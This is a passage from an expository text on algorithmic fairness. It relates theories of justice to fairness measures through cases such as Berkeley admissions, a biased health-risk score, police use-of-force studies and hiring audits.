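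This account also has a weakness. A man in group C with the same record and the same poor chances loses the same training place, but an objection to patterns of inequality between men and women doesn't cover his case. Eidelson can accept that the man has a different kind of complaint, since justice may require more than avoiding patterned inequality.

### Disagreements about principle and about causes

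Binns argues that apparent conflicts between fairness measures often come from unstated moral and empirical assumptions. Fazelpour and Lipton follow Anderson in recommending that people "seek a causal explanation of the problem" before deciding who should correct it. Moral disagreements are easier to separate from empirical ones when the facts are held fixed. The table gives three possible explanations of Austrian women's lower prospects, though the true explanation is presumably a mixture. In the entries for Hellman and Eidelson, the verdict concerns using the lower scores to withhold training.

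| | Employers reject equally qualified women | Women had fewer chances to train | Women freely choose more care work, with the same options as men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal equality | Unjust | Not unjust, if hiring is on merit | Not unjust |
| Nozick | Not unjust | Unjust only if force, theft or fraud caused it | Not unjust |
| Rawls | Unjust | Unjust | Not unjust |
| Luck egalitarianism | Unjust | Unjust | Not unjust |
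| Relational equality | Unjust if it costs women power or standing | Unjust if it costs women power or standing | Unjust if it costs women power or standing |
| Hellman | Compounds injustice | Compounds injustice if the lack of chances was unjust | No objection |
| Eidelson | Objectionable if it sustains a lasting pattern | Objectionable if it sustains a lasting pattern | Objectionable if it sustains a lasting pattern |

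Differences within a column are disagreements about principle. A Nozickian and a defender of formal equality could agree on every fact about a biased employer and still disagree about whether he had acted unjustly, and no further study of hiring would settle the question. Differences along a row show where facts would change someone's mind. Two Rawlsians on opposite sides of the AMS dispute may disagree only about how free Austrian women are to share care with men, and research could bring them closer together. Neither could persuade Eidelson by showing where the gap came from, since his objection doesn't depend on its origin. He would change his mind if the pattern proved temporary or the tiers did nothing to prolong it.

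The service's own defense is relevant to the last column. If care duties reduce women's chances of work but barely affect men's, then men and women do not face the same options, and free choice cannot be the whole explanation. But men who register care duties may do fewer hours of care than women who register them. The two groups would then be making different choices, and the missing penalty for men would be weaker evidence of unequal options than it seems.

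Some verdicts also depend on whether the training works. If WIFO had found that courses did little for people with low prospects, a defender of formal equality would not have objected to assigning those people to group B. Rawlsians and luck egalitarians could still have called the gap unjust, but they would have had to propose another remedy, such as subsidized jobs or childcare.

Data on how employers treat male and female applicants with similar qualifications would help show which column is closest to the truth. Allhutter and colleagues point out that the law allowed the AMS to collect data on employers' recruiting and hiring. The AMS used none of this data in the model, so all the variation in people's chances had to appear as a feature of the job seekers or their region.

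## How a view of injustice enters a fairness measure

Choosing a fairness measure requires a moral decision about whom to compare with whom. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to an engineering firm that has 50 vacancies, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. If the firm hires 30 men and 20 women, all of them qualified, it has hired half of the qualified applicants of each sex. This satisfies equality of opportunity, which requires equal hiring rates among qualified applicants, but violates demographic parity, which requires equal hiring rates among all applicants. To satisfy parity, the firm would have to hire 25 qualified people of each sex, giving a qualified woman a 62.5 percent chance of a job and a qualified man a chance of about 42 percent.

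Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, match fairness measures with the principles behind them. Demographic parity expresses an ideal of equal representation, while equality of opportunity expresses the idea that qualified people should have the same chance whatever their group. A firm that prefers equality of opportunity has decided that the difference between 60 and 40 is not unjust, or that hiring is the wrong place to correct it.

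*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) breaks the choice of a fairness measure into six questions. Two are about how much a decision is worth to the decision maker and to the people it affects. The other four are which groups to compare, which features give people a claim to equal consideration, whether to aim for equality or another pattern (such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible), and how much of the decision maker's own goals to sacrifice. Much of the COMPAS dispute is about what gives people a claim to equal consideration, since separation ties that claim to later behavior and sufficiency ties it to risk.

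### Three spaces and two assumptions

The choice of a fairness measure also depends on what one believes about the data. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes a decision using three "spaces", each with a way to measure the distance between any two members. The construct space contains the qualities one wants to judge, such as an applicant's intelligence or perseverance. The observed space contains the data one has, such as test scores and school grades. The decision space contains the outcomes, such as offers and rejections.

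Friedler and colleagues call a procedure fair if people who are close together in the construct space receive similar decisions. A college cannot observe the construct space directly, so it has to assume something about how its data relate to the qualities it cares about. Their paper sets out two such assumptions.

"What you see is what you get" means that the data preserve the differences between people. For any two applicants, the distance between their records is nearly the same as the distance between their real qualities. If this is true, a college can be fair by treating applicants with similar records similarly. Its errors cannot exceed the small distortion in the data plus whatever distortion its own rule adds. (A yes-or-no decision still causes trouble at the cutoff, where nearly identical people get opposite answers, as in the Austrian tiers.)

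"We're all equal" is the assumption that the relevant qualities have almost the same distribution in every group, though individuals within a group may differ a great deal. Any large gap between the groups' records must then come from how the data arose. Friedler and colleagues use the term "structural bias" for a process of observation that distorts the differences between groups more than the differences within them. They cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college entrance test, worked differently for African-American test takers. If the groups are equal, a college avoids discrimination by giving each group the same distribution of decisions.

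The two assumptions can require opposite decisions about the same people. Suppose one group of applicants averages 600 points on a test and another averages 560, with the same spread. A college has one place left. Anna, from the first group, has 610 points, and Ben, from the second, has 590. The college takes Anna if it trusts the scores, but if it wants to equalize the groups, it adds 40 points to Ben's score and takes him.

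If the scores are accurate, Anna is the better applicant and adjusting them unfairly denies her a place. If the groups are equally able and the test understates the second group's ability by 40 points, Ben is the better applicant and using the raw scores unfairly denies him a place. Which method is fair therefore depends on whether the test is accurate, and the scores alone don't show that.

Both assumptions may also be false. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that a biased test can exaggerate a real difference. If 10 points of the 40-point gap come from the test and 30 from real differences in preparation, the raw scores overstate the gap, and adding 40 points overcorrects. People who suspect bias often make the understandable but large assumption that the groups are equal, because they cannot measure how much of the gap is real.

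"We're all equal" also has two readings. The factual reading is that the groups are equally able and the data misrepresent them. The moral reading is that the groups may differ in preparation, but the college should treat them as equal because the difference comes from circumstances outside the applicants' control, such as a bad neighborhood school. The distinction matters more for a theory of injustice than for the mathematics, because both readings lead to the same adjustment. A study showing that the test is accurate would refute only the factual reading. A supporter of the moral reading could accept the study and still add the 40 points.

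The appropriate assumption depends partly on the point in applicants' lives at which the college means to judge them. A college that wants the students who are best prepared today has more reason to trust their records than one that wants those with the most potential at birth. Friedler and colleagues draw on John Roemer, a theorist of equal opportunity, who asks by what age society should have leveled the playing field, after which people should answer for their own effort. Someone who sets that age after the end of school will treat applicants' unequal schooling as something to correct.

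### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

For the fall of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, considered graduate applications from 8,442 men and 4,321 women. It admitted 3,738 of the men and 1,494 of the women. As conditional probabilities,

P(admitted | man) = 3,738/8,442 ≈ 0.443

P(admitted | woman) = 1,494/4,321 ≈ 0.346

If the university had admitted both sexes at the overall rate of 41 percent, 277 more women would have got in.

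Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, tried to find out who was responsible. The decisions lay mainly with the departments, and 85 of the 101 had data that allowed a comparison. Only four had a statistically significant shortfall of women, totalling 26 women, while six had a significant shortfall of men, totalling 64. Bickel and colleagues then added up how many women each department would have admitted if it had accepted men and women at the same rate. The university had admitted 60 more women than this total.

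The six largest departments admitted 44.5 percent of men (1,198 of 2,691) and 30.4 percent of women (557 of 1,835), according to R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*. But the gap differs greatly within each department, which shows how women's shortfall could disappear.

| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
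| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

In department A, P(admitted | man, A) is 0.62 and P(admitted | woman, A) is 0.82. Women also had the higher rate in B, D and F. The overall rate is an average of these departmental rates, weighted by where people applied. Writing d for a department,

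P(admitted | woman) = Σ P(admitted | woman, d) × P(d | woman)

where the sum runs over all departments. The same formula holds for men, but with very different weights. About half of the men applied to A or B, which accepted most of their applicants, while only 7 percent of the women did. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give both sexes the same weights, based on each department's share of all applicants. The averages are then 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women. Statisticians call a reversal of this kind Simpson's paradox.

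There are two candidate measures of fairness. Demographic parity requires P(admitted | man) = P(admitted | woman), and Berkeley clearly failed it. Conditional parity requires P(admitted | man, d) = P(admitted | woman, d) in every department d, and Berkeley came fairly close, apart from a few departments that mostly favored women. Anyone who prefers conditional parity holds that applicants' choice of department explains the gap in a way that clears the admissions committees.

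Bickel and colleagues did not blame the committees for the gap, but they concluded that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" toward fields that were more crowded, less well funded and often worse for finding a job. This was partly because the departments that were easier to enter tended to require more mathematics, and schools had not prepared girls and boys equally in it. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants in English and 2 percent of those in mechanical engineering. People who think these figures reflect free preferences will excuse the gap, whereas those who agree with Bickel and colleagues will consider it unjust and look for the remedy in schools.

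The university might also have been at fault in ways that admission rates could not reveal. Engineering professors may have had a reputation for treating women badly, so that women applied elsewhere, or the university may have given less money to departments that attracted women, leaving those departments with fewer places. In either case, the university's discrimination would have operated through the choice of department, even if every department accepted men and women at equal rates.

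Equal admission rates can hide unequal treatment even by the admissions committees. Bickel and colleagues assumed that the men and women who applied to the same department were equally well qualified, because testing this would have been very difficult. Suppose instead that a department's reputation puts off all but the most determined women. It receives applications from 100 men, 40 of them strong, and from 50 women, 30 of them strong. If it admits 40 strong men and 20 strong women, the admission rate is 40 percent for each sex, even though the department has rejected a third of the strong women and none of the strong men.

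The statistician William Kruskal raised an objection of this type soon after the original analysis. If a hidden factor affects both where people apply and whether they get in, comparing men and women within departments can give the wrong answer. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) found no later work on the example that dealt with this objection. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, they develop statistical tests that allow for such hidden factors.

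### Fair and unfair pathways

Causal methods make the disagreement about departments explicit by requiring the researcher to draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the usual diagram for Berkeley, sex can affect admission directly, for instance if a committee prefers men. It can also affect admission indirectly, by influencing which department a person applies to.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl isolated the direct path by imagining that all the women applied to the same departments but wrote "male" on the form. If there are no hidden common causes, one can estimate the result by applying each department's admission rate for men to the women who applied there. In the six largest departments, about 555 women would have got in, compared with the 557 who did. On this estimate, the whole 14-point gap between men's and women's admission rates comes from the choice of department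 rather than the direct path.

This total combines departments that differed in opposite directions. Department A admitted 22 more women than it would have at its rate for men, while C and E together admitted 32 fewer. Chance could explain the shortfalls in C and E, but not the surplus in A. Bhadane and colleagues point out that the average direct effect can be zero even when individual departments discriminate, if some favor men and others favor women.

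A path-specific fairness method then forbids some paths and permits others. Researchers who discuss Berkeley usually label the direct path unfair and the path through department choice fair. With these labels, the six departments pass as a whole. If a researcher labels the path through departments unfair as well, the entire 14-point gap counts against the university, and fairness requires demographic parity. The data and the diagram are the same in both analyses. The researcher must choose the label, based on a theory of injustice and a belief about why people apply where they do. For example, a Rawlsian who thinks that girls had fewer chances to learn mathematics would call the department path unfair, while someone who asks only that committees choose on merit would not.

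Schwöbel and Remmers consider a job that requires an engineering degree. Having such a degree correlates with being male in many countries, but an employer may have good reason to require one, so a causal method might allow gender to affect hiring through this requirement. The cultural and historical reasons why few women study engineering would then remain unexamined. They add that modeling the whole causal process behind such a pattern is usually difficult and often infeasible.

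An employer can reasonably reply that it needs engineers, and that calling the path "fair" only means that the employer may take degrees into account. An employer who uses the label this way assigns responsibility for the inequality to others, such as schools or universities, without denying that the inequality is unjust. Separate labels for the judgement that an employer may consider degrees and the judgement that the inequality is not unjust would be clearer, since people who defend a path as fair do not always say which they mean.

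With explicit labels, two people can at least see which arrow they disagree about. Their discussion still depends on the diagram, and some critics doubt that sex or race can be treated as a cause separate from the rest of a person's life.

### Spending as a measure of medical need

Some fairness disputes are easier to resolve because the parties agree about what a decision is for. Many American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to select patients for programs that provide extra care, such as more nursing support and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used score at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

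The hospital automatically put patients forward for its program if they scored at or above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. This happened because the algorithm predicted what a patient would cost, which its developers used as a stand-in for need. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, a difference Obermeyer and colleagues attributed largely to unequal access to care and unequal treatment by the health system. In a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of those put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

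The score was close to calibrated for cost, meaning Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. Someone who tested it for sufficiency with spending as the outcome would have approved it, but testing it with illness as the outcome would have exposed the problem.

Critics could object to the score without a theory of justice, because the program was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs and the score selected some healthier people over sicker ones. A believer in formal equality can object that equally sick patients received unequal treatment. Luck egalitarians and relational egalitarians would object too, and even a hospital manager with no view about justice would want the program to reach the patients it was meant for. Critics also didn't have to settle why Black patients were sicker or why the system spent less on them, because the remedy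 was the same whatever the explanation.

The researchers could also check the bills against diagnoses and laboratory results, which were closer to the quality that mattered. They therefore did not have to assume that the bills reflected that quality accurately, or that the groups were equal. Berkeley had no comparable record of which departments women would have chosen if their schooling had been different.

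Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer, using national data on about 3.7 million patients. Under the original score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. A new score that combined predictions of health and cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

The agreement depends on the program's purpose. If an insurer had openly designed the program to save money, predicting future cost would have been sensible. Critics would then have had to argue that an insurer ought to allocate extra care by need, and that argument does require a view about justice.

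### Evidence that depends on an injustice

Better measurement cannot resolve a dispute over data that are accurate but predictive only because of an injustice. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, propose a test for such cases. They compare two systems for sending out police patrols. One uses past crime records to predict where crime will happen. The other responds to reports of violent crime by scanning footage from cameras spread evenly across the city.

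A policing system that detects crimes with cameras and one that predicts them from past records both send more officers to minority neighborhoods, where violent crime is more common. Innocent residents there face more stops and searches under either system, so Hellman's charge of compounding injustice applies to both. Yet to Loi and colleagues the predictive system seems less fair, and they think the difference lies in the evidence. In a just society, cameras would still show where a crime was taking place, but records of past crime might no longer predict where the next one would happen.

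The test has four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence relevant to the outcome.
2. Decide whether this mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a nearby world without the unjust mechanism, and ask whether the evidence would still be informative about the outcome.
4. If it would, the evidence passes. If not, it fails.

Loi and colleagues trace the pattern in the crime records to redlining, the practice of denying mortgages and other services to people in minority neighborhoods. In their account, redlining led to segregation and disinvestment, which led to underfunded schools and a lack of jobs, and the resulting poverty led to crime. Without redlining and segregation, they argue, crime would probably be spread more evenly, and its past locations would be poor predictors of future crime. So the records fail the test. But records of thefts at a busy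 station pass, because crowds and distraction would attract pickpockets in a just society too. A series of recent break-ins on one block also passes as evidence that another may follow. Whether data pass therefore depends on why they are predictive, and the same kind of data can pass in one place and fail in another.

COMPAS does badly on this test. Loi and colleagues think that factors such as prior arrests, address and employment predict reoffending largely because of patterns that would disappear in a just society. They suggest a score could pass if it relied only on facts about the case, such as how serious the alleged offense was, whether the defendant made credible threats, or whether he said he would flee.

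The medical examples concern a scarce drug that works less well for some patients. A genetic variant that interferes with the drug passes the test because the biology would be the same in any society. Type 2 diabetes passes for the same reason, even though injustice has made it more common in some communities. Low income and unstable housing fail the test. They predict poor results because patients struggle to attend appointments or store their medicine, and a fairer society would remove these obstacles.

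Loi and colleagues accept that denying patients the drug would make disadvantaged people worse off, whether the reason is diabetes or poverty. But they see a practical difference. A hospital can offer a poor patient transport or help with housing, and the drug may then work as well as it does for anyone else. Such help will not make the drug work better in a patient whose diabetes blocks its effect.

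Under this principle, officials should be more cautious about using evidence that fails the test to impose burdens, such as extra patrols, jail or the loss of treatment, but they have an additional reason to use it for support. A city can use crime records to decide where to install street lighting or pay for mediation, and health services can use a high predicted risk of diabetes to direct preventive care to the people who need it. The principle places no extra restriction on evidence that passes. A blood alcohol test, for example, can justify suspending a driver's license or offering counseling.

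Under this principle, some uses of the gap between men's and women's scores at the Austrian employment service would be more objectionable than others. If women had lower scores because employers discriminated, being female would predict unemployment only because of an injustice. The service should then hesitate to withhold training from a woman on this basis, and it would have a further reason to offer her more. Punishment and support are not always so easy to distinguish. Loi and colleagues concede that even a police patrol can be supportive if the officers behave like helpful neighbors, though residents and officers may disagree about whether they do.

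Loi and colleagues argue that the test requires reasonable confidence, rather than certainty, about what a world without structural injustice would be like, and that people can base this confidence on existing evidence and causal theories. They are answering the objection that nobody can know what such a world would be like, because redlining and segregation have affected so much of American life that removing them might change almost everything else. Eyewitnesses in a just society could almost certainly still report a suspect running from a crime. ZIP codes would probably not predict who repays a loan if there had been no segregation or racial inequality in wealth.

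The reply works well for these examples, which are near the extremes. Prior convictions are a harder case. Loi and colleagues suggest that the correlation between past and future offending could well disappear in a society without racial discrimination. This seems doubtful, since some people would presumably still be more impulsive or violent than others. More likely, prior convictions would still have some predictive value, but less than they do now. A test that evidence can only pass or fail gives little guidance about such a case. One could instead ask how much of the predictive value would remain, but judges would then need an estimate that nobody can reliably make.

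The test also takes a view of injustice as an input, as path-specific methods do. Someone has to decide at step two which mechanisms are unjust. A Nozickian, for example, might condemn the government's part in redlining but accept a private bank's refusal to lend. People who agree that redlining and segregation were wrong have only step three left to disagree about. Some will think that crime in American cities would be far less concentrated without this history, and others that it would be much the same.

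## What counts as evidence of social hierarchy

People who agree on what would make an inequality unjust still need to find out how it arose. Researchers study this with evidence ranging from simple counts to experiments with invented job applicants. Most of it is evidence of discrimination, which is not the same as hierarchy. An employer can discriminate in a society without lasting ranks, and a hierarchy can persist after the discrimination that created it has ended.

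### Raw and adjusted gaps

The simplest evidence is a difference in rates between groups. Fryer (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force*, examined about five million stops that New York City police made between 2003 and 2013 under the Stop and Frisk program. Officers were more than 50 percent more likely to use force when they stopped Black or Hispanic people than when they stopped white people. Force here ranges from putting hands on someone to striking them with a baton. A critic may infer that police treat Black and Hispanic people worse, but the people stopped in each group may also differ in ways that affect the use of force.

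Fryer also looked at whom the police stop, and the result depended heavily on the benchmark. For the same stops, he found large racial differences if he assumed that officers stop people for no particular reason, but very little evidence of bias if he assumed that they are trying to prevent violent crime.

Researchers therefore try to compare people who are alike in other respects. After Fryer adjusted for 125 variables, including civilians' behavior, the precinct and the year, the odds that police used force were still 18 percent higher for Black civilians and 12 percent higher for Hispanic civilians than for white ones. A gap also remained among people who had no weapon or contraband, were not arrested and, according to officers, complied fully.

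Like the Austrian model's coefficient for sex, an adjusted gap can overstate discrimination if the researcher leaves out a relevant factor. It can also understate discrimination if the researcher includes what economists call a "bad control", a factor that discrimination has already affected. Chicago Booth describes an argument over two studies that adjusted for applicants' credit scores and debts. The journalist Michael Hobbes mocked this approach for removing the influence of every other racist system and then finding no racism.

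A researcher who wants to know whether a bank treats equally creditworthy applicants alike has to adjust for creditworthiness. But if the question is whether Black families are at a disadvantage in buying a home, the same adjustment can hide part of that disadvantage, because earlier discrimination by employers or lenders may have lowered their credit scores.

### Experiments with fictitious applicants

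In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers invented applications and assign the names at random. Any difference in the average response larger than chance would produce must then come from the names.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, each in a different county. They sent each vacancy four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. Employers contacted 24 percent of the applicants within 30 days, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. A Black applicant would therefore have to send about 9 percent more applications than a white applicant to hear from the same number of employers.

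Companies differed widely around this average. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of wrongly identified companies to 5 percent, or about one of the 23. Employers contacted men and women equally often on average, but some companies favored men and others favored women.

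*Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer audit of 36,880 applications to 9,220 job advertisements for new college graduates. In the paper's model, discrimination increases with the share of a hiring decision that rests on subjective judgement instead of facts the employer can verify. This is compatible with Kline and colleagues' earlier finding that racial gaps were much smaller at companies that handled recruitment centrally. Those gaps varied little with the software that ran the companies' hiring websites, so screening algorithms probably did not explain the differences between companies.

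Experiments that send employers equally good résumés under different names are strong evidence that some employers treat applicants differently because of their names. But they cover only the first contact between employer and applicant, and a name may suggest social class as well as race. Because the résumés are equally good, the experiments also cannot detect any disadvantage in gaining the qualifications listed on them.

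### Marginal and average cases in outcome tests

An outcome test starts from the results of decisions. If police search Black drivers on weaker grounds than white drivers, they should find contraband less often when they search Black drivers. The researcher compares these "hit rates" and infers the standard the officers applied, without needing to know everything they saw.

A hit rate is an average over everyone the police searched, but the standard concerns the people whom officers only just decided to search. Suppose police search 200 Black drivers, half with a 20 percent chance of carrying drugs and half with an 80 percent chance. The hit rate is 50 percent. They also search 400 white drivers, 300 with a 40 percent chance and 100 with an 80 percent chance. The hit rate is again 50 percent, which suggests equal treatment. But if the police let white drivers with a 20 percent chance go,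 they held Black drivers to a harsher standard.

The test can also indicate bias when officers apply the same standard to both groups. Suppose they search every driver who has at least a 20 percent chance of carrying contraband. If one group has 100 drivers at 20 percent and 100 at 80 percent, its hit rate is 50 percent. If the other has 300 drivers at 20 percent and 100 at 80 percent, its hit rate is 35 percent.

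Researchers can sometimes get closer to the marginal cases. David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang did this by using differences in strictness between bail judges. A defendant whom a lenient judge would release and a strict judge would detain is close to the margin. They found bias against Black defendants in Miami and Philadelphia. The method works because courts assign similar defendants to different judges more or less by chance, and few other decisions are assigned that way.

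### Police records and the missing encounters

Fryer's result on police shootings started a dispute about what official records can show. For Houston, he compared shootings by officers with a random sample of arrests in which lethal force might have been justified, such as those for resisting arrest or assaulting an officer. After adjustment, officers were 27 percent less likely to shoot at Black suspects than at suspects who were neither Black nor Hispanic. The estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant, and Fryer concluded that he could detect no racial difference in shootings once an encounter had begun. He warned that the departments had volunteered their data and that officers might give biased accounts of events.

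Everyone in such data has already had an encounter that the police chose to record. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *On Arrest Filters and Empirical Inferences* raised the possibility early on that bias in the use of lesser force affects who enters the pool of arrests. If officers arrest Black people for resisting on weaker grounds, the pool will contain more Black suspects who posed little danger, and officers will have shot a smaller share of the Black suspects in it. Durlauf and Heckman (2020) also raised the problem of selection in a comment on Fryer's article.

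*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows how large the error can be. Suppose police see 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people in the same circumstances. They stop everyone who seems to be committing a serious crime, but stop only Black people for minor suspicious behavior.

| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Seen by police | 1,000 | 1,000 |
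| Stopped for something serious | 100 | 100 |
| Force used in those stops | 30 | 30 |
| Stopped for something minor | 0 | 100 |
| Force used in those stops | 0 | 10 |
| Force per recorded stop | 30% | 20% |
| Force per 1,000 people seen | 30 | 40 |

The records seem to show a bias against white people, because the unnecessary stops of Black people bring down their average. In fact Black people suffered ten additional uses of force because of their race. Knox and colleagues' correction is

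share of minority stops with discriminatory force = recorded gap + ρ × rate of force in white stops

where ρ is the share of minority stops that police would not have made if the person had been white. Here ρ is 0.5, so the result is −0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.05. Five percent of 200 stops is ten, which matches the table.

The real records do not include ρ, since they leave out the people whom police saw and ignored. Knox and colleagues took a value of 0.32 for Black civilians from an earlier analysis of the New York stops. Hit rates from another study implied a minimum of 0.34. Without the correction, about 10 percent of the force that New York police used against Black and Hispanic people was discriminatory. With it, the figure was 39 percent. (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026), in *Corrigendum*, report that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 for Black civilians in one table, which changed those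 results only slightly.)

The calculation assumes that police never stop white people in circumstances where they would ignore minorities, and that, after adjustment, they meet both groups in comparable circumstances. The records cannot confirm either assumption. The 39 percent estimate depends on both, but the 10 percent figure depends on the much less plausible assumption that police never discriminate in making stops. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, prefer to compare the overall risk of force as a ratio. They also found that ignoring selection may severely understate the disparity.

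Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, are more optimistic about studying people who have already passed through a biased stage. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads an arrest report and decides whether to bring charges. Even if the arrest was discriminatory, researchers can ask whether the prosecutor would have decided differently had the report described the suspect as a different race. They can estimate this by comparing similar reports, provided the reports contain everything relevant that the prosecutor saw.

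Their approach would compare only what happens after the stops in the table. A researcher who knew how serious each stop was would find equal treatment in the serious ones and have no white people to compare in the minor ones. This would correctly describe how officers behave after a stop, but it would miss the ten uses of force that followed from biased stops. A researcher who didn't know how serious the stops were would get both questions wrong. Knox and colleagues make this point in their rejoinder, *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*. Gaebler and colleagues' condition is fairly believable for a prosecutor working from a file, but much less so for an officer reacting to movements and suspicions that nobody wrote down.

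Better data can remove some of the guesswork. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used phone locations from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida, which show how fast people drove whether or not the police stopped them. Minority drivers were 24 to 33 percent more likely to get a speeding citation than white drivers traveling at the same speed. A commentary, *New data fill long-standing gaps in the study of policing* (2025), presents this approach as a way forward. The approach will be harder to apply to police violence, because phone data don't capture how threatening someone seemed.

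### Direct and systemic discrimination

The ten uses of force in the table came from an earlier decision, and the same thing can happen in hiring. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, define direct discrimination as treating people from different groups differently when the decision maker has the same information about them. Total discrimination is the gap between equally qualified people from different groups. Systemic discrimination is the part of that gap that comes from discrimination in other decisions, so

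total discrimination = direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

Suppose an employer hires everyone with a strong reference and nobody without one. Among qualified applicants, 80 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other have such a reference. The hiring gap between them is therefore 30 points, but none of it is direct discrimination, because the employer treats people with the same references identically. If the difference in references comes from biased referees, all 30 points are systemic discrimination. A correspondence experiment that gave both groups the same references would not detect this discrimination.

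Now suppose the employer also turns away a tenth of the second group's applicants with strong references. It then hires 45 percent of that group, and the total gap is 35 points. One can attribute 5 points to the employer (a tenth of 50) and 30 to the references. Or one can calculate how much the employer's bias would lower the hiring rate of a group with the first group's references, which gives 8 points to the employer (a tenth of 80) and 27 to the references. Both calculations are correct, and Bohren and colleagues suggest averaging them.

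The size of systemic discrimination also depends on what the researcher holds equal between groups. Bohren and colleagues imagine a doctor who decides which patients to screen for cancer. Among patients with identical files, white patients are slightly less likely to be recommended for screening. But nurses write the files, and they use more serious language for white patients. Among patients who told the nurse the same things, Black patients are slightly less likely to be recommended. Among patients with the same actual cancer status, Black patients are much less likely to be recommended, partly because they know less about their parents' illnesses. An experiment that tested only the doctor would find discrimination against white patients, even though the doctor was only partly correcting for the nurses' bias.

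Bohren and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, they sent applications to companies in the car industry that Kline and colleagues had found to discriminate heavily. Among applicants without experience, 25.6 percent of those with white names and 13.2 percent of those with Black names received a callback. Among applicants with one earlier job in the industry, the figures were 31 and 27 percent. A study of experienced applicants alone would therefore find a gap of only 4 points, even though Black applicants have a harder time getting experience. Bohren and colleagues combined these results with the number of local vacancies and a survey of 107 hiring managers about how often callbacks lead to offers. They estimated that in a typical local market, systemic discrimination made up nearly half of total discrimination in the second round of hiring. They calculated this share without following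 real workers from one job to the next.

In the second experiment, a large language model wrote letters of recommendation for science and engineering jobs from résumés that were identical except for a male or female name. The letters for men and women differed in ways that earlier studies had found in letters written by people. The researchers then showed 296 hiring managers three kinds of application: a man's name with a letter written for a man, a woman's name with the same letter, and a woman's name with a letter written for a woman. Changing only the name made no significant difference. Changing the letter as well lowered the rated likelihood of hiring by 0.29 standard deviations and the expected wage by 0.31, so nearly all of the disadvantage came from the wording. Because the managers were rating invented candidates, the experiment is better evidence that such wording can matter than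 of how much it disadvantages women in practice.

### Sowell's objection and the reply

The economist Thomas Sowell thinks people are far too quick to infer discrimination from unequal outcomes. In *Discrimination and Disparities* (2018), he argues that success usually has several prerequisites, and that someone who lacks one of them may fail completely. A person with a two-thirds chance of having each of five prerequisites has only about a 13 percent chance of having them all. He concludes that very uneven outcomes are normal, even without bias.

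Sowell notes that among National Merit finalists from families with five children, firstborns outnumbered all their younger siblings combined, though the children had the same parents and home. He also notes that American lenders turned down Black mortgage applicants more often than white ones, and white applicants more often than Asian American ones. Few people would explain the second gap by discrimination against white applicants, so he sees no reason to assume that discrimination explains the first. Age, location, culture and family habits all differ between groups, so equal outcomes would be surprising.

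Sowell's argument is a good one against treating a raw gap as proof, but it doesn't show that any particular gap arose without discrimination. The arithmetic of prerequisites can also support a claim of discrimination. If members of one group have a 90 percent chance of meeting each of five requirements, 59 percent meet them all. If members of another group have an 80 percent chance, only 33 percent do. Differences in age or habits could produce those ten-point shortfalls, but so could a little discrimination by teachers, referees and employers at each stage. The experiment on work experience is an example of such accumulation.

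The siblings are also an imperfect comparison because younger children don't live in poorer neighborhoods than their eldest siblings or pass their birth order on to their own children. A racial gap that recurs in many areas of life and lasts for generations needs an explanation that a gap between siblings does not. That explanation may still involve culture or choice, and one has to compare it with the alternatives.

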